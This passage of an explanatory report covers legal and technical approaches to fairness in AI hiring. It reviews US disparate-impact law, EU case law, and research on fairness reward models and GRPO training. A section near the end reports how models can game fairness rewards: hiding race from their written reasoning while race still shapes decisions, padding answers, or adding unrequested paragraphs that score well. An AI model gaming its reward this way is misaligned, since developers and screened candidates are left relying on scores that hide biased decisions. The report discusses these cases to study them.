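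The Trump administration's Justice Department took a position on that conflict in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. In its summary, the department argues that making employers liable for unequal outcomes, whatever their likely intent, pressures them to discriminate by race. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the opinion would require workers to prove that a specific policy caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. The office also found that the race-conscious hiring preferences encouraged by the EEOC's guidelines violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

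Opponents argue that employers still need to watch for unequal outcomes. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, criticised the agency's retreat from disparate-impact enforcement and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". An algorithm that never receives applicants' race could still reject far more Black applicants based on other details, and a ban on disparate treatment alone might not prohibit this. Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

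Employers who stop testing could still lose in court because the opinion isn't law. They can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC told its offices to close their disparate-impact investigations by the end of September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), but it gave the people who had complained the right to sue. State law also allows such claims, according to Littler. The four-fifths rule comes from separate federal guidelines, which the EEOC also planned to withdraw. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported.

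The exploration study shows how an algorithm can raise both legal problems. The table applies the four-fifths rule to the study's shares of applicants and interviews, but this is only a rough check because the figures combine many jobs.

| Who chose | Group chosen least often | Group chosen most often | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Black or Hispanic | White | 60% |
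| Ordinary algorithm | Black or Hispanic | White | 22% |
| Exploration bonus | Asian | Black or Hispanic | 40% |
| Exploration bonus without race, ethnicity or gender | White | Asian | 73% |

All four fall short of 80%, although the version without race, ethnicity or gender comes closest. The full exploration algorithm would also fail a paired test, because changing an applicant's race can change both the estimate and the bonus. Its creators say that it avoids setting aside interview slots by race, but that wouldn't necessarily protect it from a claim of disparate treatment. Removing race, ethnicity and gender makes the algorithm easier to defend, but it slightly reduces estimated hiring and more sharply reduces interviews of Black and Hispanic applicants.

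### How EU law compares

*Hiring as Exploration* likens disparate treatment to direct discrimination in EU law, and disparate impact to indirect discrimination. EU law also lets member states allow "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could put a less qualified candidate ahead of a more qualified one.

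A diversity bonus that only broke ties, and left room to consider each candidate individually, would therefore be more likely to be lawful in the EU than one that added a fixed number of points. The bonus in the hiring game adds fixed points, so it can outweigh a real difference in expected success. This makes it effective against a false belief but hard to defend when the belief is true.

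## Building fairness into the training reward

A diversity bonus works only while it stays in the prompt, and a fairness instruction needs retesting whenever the prompt changes. Developers could instead build fairness into the score they use to select a model's answers or train the model. That score usually comes from a reward model, a separate program that reads an answer and outputs a number. The published methods score quite different things, and some don't change the model that makes the decisions.

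### Weighting answers by the fairness of their reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, leave the decision-making model as it is. They have it answer each question 32 times with written reasoning. A smaller model then scores every step of the reasoning from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair), and the answers vote, with more weight for those whose reasoning scored higher:

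answer's score = average score of its reasoning steps

answer's weight = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all the answers

When T is high, every answer counts almost equally, as in a simple majority vote, but when T is near zero, only the highest-scoring answer counts.

The paper includes two real answers about whether a 21-year-old Black defendant with no earlier charges would reoffend. One treated his age, race and sex as neutral and concluded that the risk was low. The other cited higher reoffending rates among Black people and concluded that it was high. The table adds an invented third answer.

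| Answer | Score | Weight at T = 0.2 | Weight at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, race treated as neutral | 0.931 | 58% | 39% |
| High risk, race cited as a reason | 0.699 | 18% | 29% |
| High risk (invented) | 0.750 | 24% | 31% |

"High risk" wins both a simple majority vote and the vote at T = 0.8. "Low risk" wins at T = 0.2, the setting used in most of the tests. But even at T = 0.2, the fairest answer counts only about three times as much as the one that cites race, so biased answers of that kind would still win if they made up more than about three quarters of the 32 answers.

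To train the scoring model, Hall and colleagues sampled reasoning from four Llama models on 4,395 questions from BBQ, a question set designed to bring out stereotypes. Many BBQ questions give too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched human labels 75% of the time in a small check, but most steps are unbiased, so even careless labellers would often agree. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people was 0.23, compared with 0.61 between people.

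The researchers then tried the method on three other tasks: predicting whether US defendants would reoffend, deciding whether to remove online comments, and guessing people's occupations from short biographies. Most tests used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The researchers measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups, which is a different standard from both equal treatment and even allocation. For example, if a model wrongly labels as high risk 40% of the Black defendants who don't reoffend and 25% of the white defendants who don't, the gap is 15 percentage points.

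That gap shrank by 25% to 75% for defendants, and the gaps for comments and occupations shrank by up to 40% and by more than 20%, respectively. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, with a gain of around four points for comments. A fairness instruction also reduced some gaps but lowered accuracy a lot. This comparison may favor the weighted vote, though, because the instruction was apparently tested on single answers, not on a vote over 32.

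Some large gaps remained. For comments mentioning Christians or Muslims, the combined gap in two kinds of error started above 60 points and fell by just over 10. With Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, the gap in how many actual reoffenders it identified was wider than under a simple majority vote.

### Constraining the reward model

A reward model normally learns from pairs of answers in which a person chose one over the other. It turns the two scores into a probability that the person would choose the one they did:

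p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

Ordinary training tries to make p high on average. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, also require p to be about equally high for every group. In simplified form, their objective is:

min over the reward model, max over λ ≥ 0: prediction error + λ × (gap between groups − tolerance)

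Here λ is a penalty that the training algorithm raises while the gap exceeds the tolerance. Suppose p averages 75% in cases involving men and 65% in cases involving women, and the tolerance is 2 points. The penalty grows until closing most of the 10-point gap improves the reward model's total score.

There are three versions of the constraint:

- **Demographic parity** requires the same average p for every group.
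- **Equalized odds** requires this separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires it within each category of some characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

These names usually describe decisions about people, but here they describe how well a reward model predicts preferences, so demographic parity doesn't mean equal hiring rates. The counterfactual version compares different cases in the same category rather than changing the group in one case, as a paired test does.

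### What the proofs guarantee

Choi and colleagues prove that the reward model's gap ends up close to the tolerance, given enough training and enough data on the smallest group. They then consider what happens when a developer uses the reward to retrain a language model. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the distance from the original model. A large β preserves the original model's abilities and its biases, while a small β lets it follow the new reward. They prove a limit on the damage:

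unfairness after training ≤ unfairness before + √(2 × distance from the original model)

This doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the limit is loose. A distance of 0.02 allows unfairness to rise by 20 percentage points, and a distance of 0.5 allows a rise of 100, which rules out nothing. Another proof shows that at some settings, neither fairness nor accuracy can improve without some loss of the other. A best set of trade-offs therefore exists, but the proof doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness.

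The most important result for an employer is the claim that a model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The argument in the proof is that bigger differences in reward produce bigger differences in the model's answers, so a smaller gap in the reward model must give a smaller gap in the trained model. This doesn't follow if the gap that matters is in decisions.

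Suppose the people who supplied the preferences wanted banks to lend to men and refuse women. The table compares two hypothetical reward models, assuming that the language model starts with equal probabilities for each answer and ends up with the probabilities that the reward model assigns.

| What the reward model learned | p for men's cases | p for women's cases | Gap in p | Loans to men | Loans to women |
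|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both preferences | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% | 20% |
| Only the preference about men | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 80% | 50% |

The first reward model satisfies demographic parity perfectly, yet it produces a lending gap twice as large. The constraint can stop a reward model from serving one group's preferences better than another's, but a reward model that has learned a prejudice equally well for both groups can still satisfy the constraint.

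Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people whose demographic details are known. They used three small language models and tested them on BBQ. On the questions with too little information, Gemma 2 2B's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity, 10.6 with counterfactual fairness and 13.0 with equalized odds. Its accuracy on those questions fell by at most about a point, from 63.9%. Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 2.5 1.5B also became less biased, but by smaller amounts.

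These results compare the constrained reward models with the original language models. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences would have been a better baseline, because any training on PRISM might have helped. The reward models only picked among the listed answers, so this test didn't show whether a language model retrained with them would improve too.

A separate test of statistical predictors on US census employment data did include an unconstrained baseline. Requiring demographic parity cut the gap on that measure from 3.7 points to 0.7 without reducing accuracy, but the gap in equalized odds, another fairness standard, stayed at about 11 points.

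### Rewarding less biased text

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, retrain the language model itself. For each prompt, the model writes four continuations, and a reward model scores each from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

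If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The advantages are then −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last continuation more likely and the others less likely, so it favors the least bad continuation even if all four are biased. The drawback is that scores of 0.92, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.96 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference between four good answers can count as much as a large one.

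The researchers compared this with two established methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, so the model doesn't learn from its own attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores the model's own answers too, but compares each score with one predicted by another network trained at the same time. If that network predicts badly, the training signal is noisy.

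Researchers trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights and no earlier training on human preferences, on about 21,000 prompts. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts test for toxic text, and TruthfulQA tests knowledge of common misconceptions.

| Test | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
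| Correct "can't tell" answers on BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO reduced bias the most, with no sign of lost knowledge. A version of DPO that used the model's own answers barely improved on the untrained model. When GRPO used groups of four continuations, the trained model chose "can't tell" on BBQ less often than the one in three expected from random guessing. Groups of eight raised the figure to 37.8%. Some of the reward model's training sentences also came from BBQ, so the test is not fully independent.

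In a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO cut toxicity by about a quarter on both tests, but the model's answers on BBQ became slightly more stereotyped, and the share it answered correctly fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. Reddy and colleagues suggest the decline occurred because the training data contained too few questions like those in BBQ. If so, a developer can't count on a reward for inoffensive text to improve judgments that the training didn't cover.

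### Rewarding equally good answers

A reward can also include something closer to a paired test. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. A language model labelled 1,737 of the pairs as requests that should get the same response. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on examples that didn't refer to people, then used GRPO to make it more helpful.

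Ordinary GRPO widened the gaps between groups on yes-or-no cases from the set by Tamkin and colleagues. The reward model was partly responsible, because it scored answers slightly higher under the prompt they were written for. The language model could therefore raise its score by tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender. The reward model also gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person (69% of comparisons) or a man (74%). A constant preference of this kind has no effect in GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

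The researchers' most successful remedy works on both prompts at once. For a gender pair, it takes the answers written for the man and swaps the gendered words, so that they refer to a woman. It then scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers originally written for her. It does the same in the other direction, and training reduces a penalty:

penalty = ½ × (gap in average score under her prompt)² + ½ × (gap in average score under his prompt)²

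This version kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and three other language models rated its open-ended answers as the most even-handed. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Another version, which pushed the model to use the same words for both people, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse in open-ended answers. An employer that wants written assessments of candidates would need to test the assessments for bias as well as the final yes-or-no decisions.

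### How a model could earn the score without deciding fairly

None of these four methods directly rewards a fair hiring decision.

| Method | What earns a high score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Reasoning without stereotypes | An influence that the reasoning leaves out |
| Choi and colleagues | Answers that people prefer, predicted equally well for each group | A prejudice in those preferences |
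| Reddy and colleagues | Text without biased wording | Politely worded discrimination |
| Demir and colleagues | Equally good answers for both people | Different advice of equal quality |

Scoring a model's reasoning for fairness can reward it for not mentioning race. The scoring model gave nearly the same score to an answer that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other facts (0.744) and to one that relied on the stereotype (0.745). Hall and colleagues suspect that the training labels caused this, because GPT-4o-mini flagged any mention of a statistical link between a group and an outcome, while people took the context into account. A model trained on this score could learn to leave race out of its reasoning while race still affected its decisions, as already happens with some résumés.

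Averaging over steps also lets harmless steps raise a biased answer's score. The answer that called a defendant high risk partly because of race scored 0.699 over four steps. Adding ten harmless steps scoring 0.9 each would raise that to 0.84 without changing the argument or the decision. This matters little while developers use the score only to choose among answers, because the model isn't learning from it. It would matter more if they used the score in reinforcement learning, which Hall and colleagues propose as future work.

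Models have already scored well in ways that wouldn't help with decisions. After BiasGRPO training, Phi-2 continued a comment about a "jihadist in the WH" with a remark about a friend who had been in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues count this as a success because the model didn't go along with the premise. Changing the subject is reasonable for a chatbot, but a screening model has to accept or reject someone. If it rejects one candidate and accepts an otherwise identical one from another group, a reward model that reads each answer separately has nothing to penalise, because the word "reject" contains no biased language.

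In one version that Demir and colleagues tested, the reward was an answer's average score under both prompts. The model began adding whole unrequested paragraphs about the person's race or gender. The researchers suspect that these paragraphs scored well whichever group the prompt named. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same problem outside fairness, where a model that repeatedly revises its work to satisfy another model can keep raising its score while the real quality falls.

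A more direct approach is to train on decisions with known right answers and track errors by group. *EQPO* (2025) does this for medical questions. It adapts GRPO to give patient groups different weights during training, and measures the largest difference in performance between groups defined by gender or age. One version infers the groups by clustering, without demographic records. Hiring is harder to score this way because the employer doesn't know how rejected candidates would have performed.

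### Training over repeated decisions

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a language model to be fair over repeated decisions with feedback. The methods above treat each answer separately or compare answers to a pair of prompts, so they don't address a bias that forms over 40 rounds of hiring. Reinforcement learning made models explore more in the button games, but it rewarded only success.

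Researchers have studied the problem for other kinds of algorithm. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) trains agents for hiring and fraud detection and measures fairness over a series of decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the decision-maker sees results for only some people, as an employer does for those it hires. It also points out that standard models of exploration assume current decisions don't affect who appears later, so they leave out some of the feedback that makes unfairness persist.

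Requiring fairness in each decision can interfere with fairness over time. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) cites earlier work in which a ban on using a person's group directly made long-term fairness harder to achieve. But its own analysis finds that another short-term standard, based on how much people benefit from decisions, needn't conflict with long-term fairness.

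For language models, a first experiment could use the hiring game. The model would play several complete games from the same opening, and each game would earn points for successful hires and lose points for a high stratification index. GRPO could then reinforce the choices made in the higher-scoring games. Some games would need villages that really differ, because otherwise the model could score well by rotating every time. Luck would be a serious problem. Even random choices produce quite different indices from one 40-round game to the next, so training might need a very large number of games to reward good choices instead of lucky ones.
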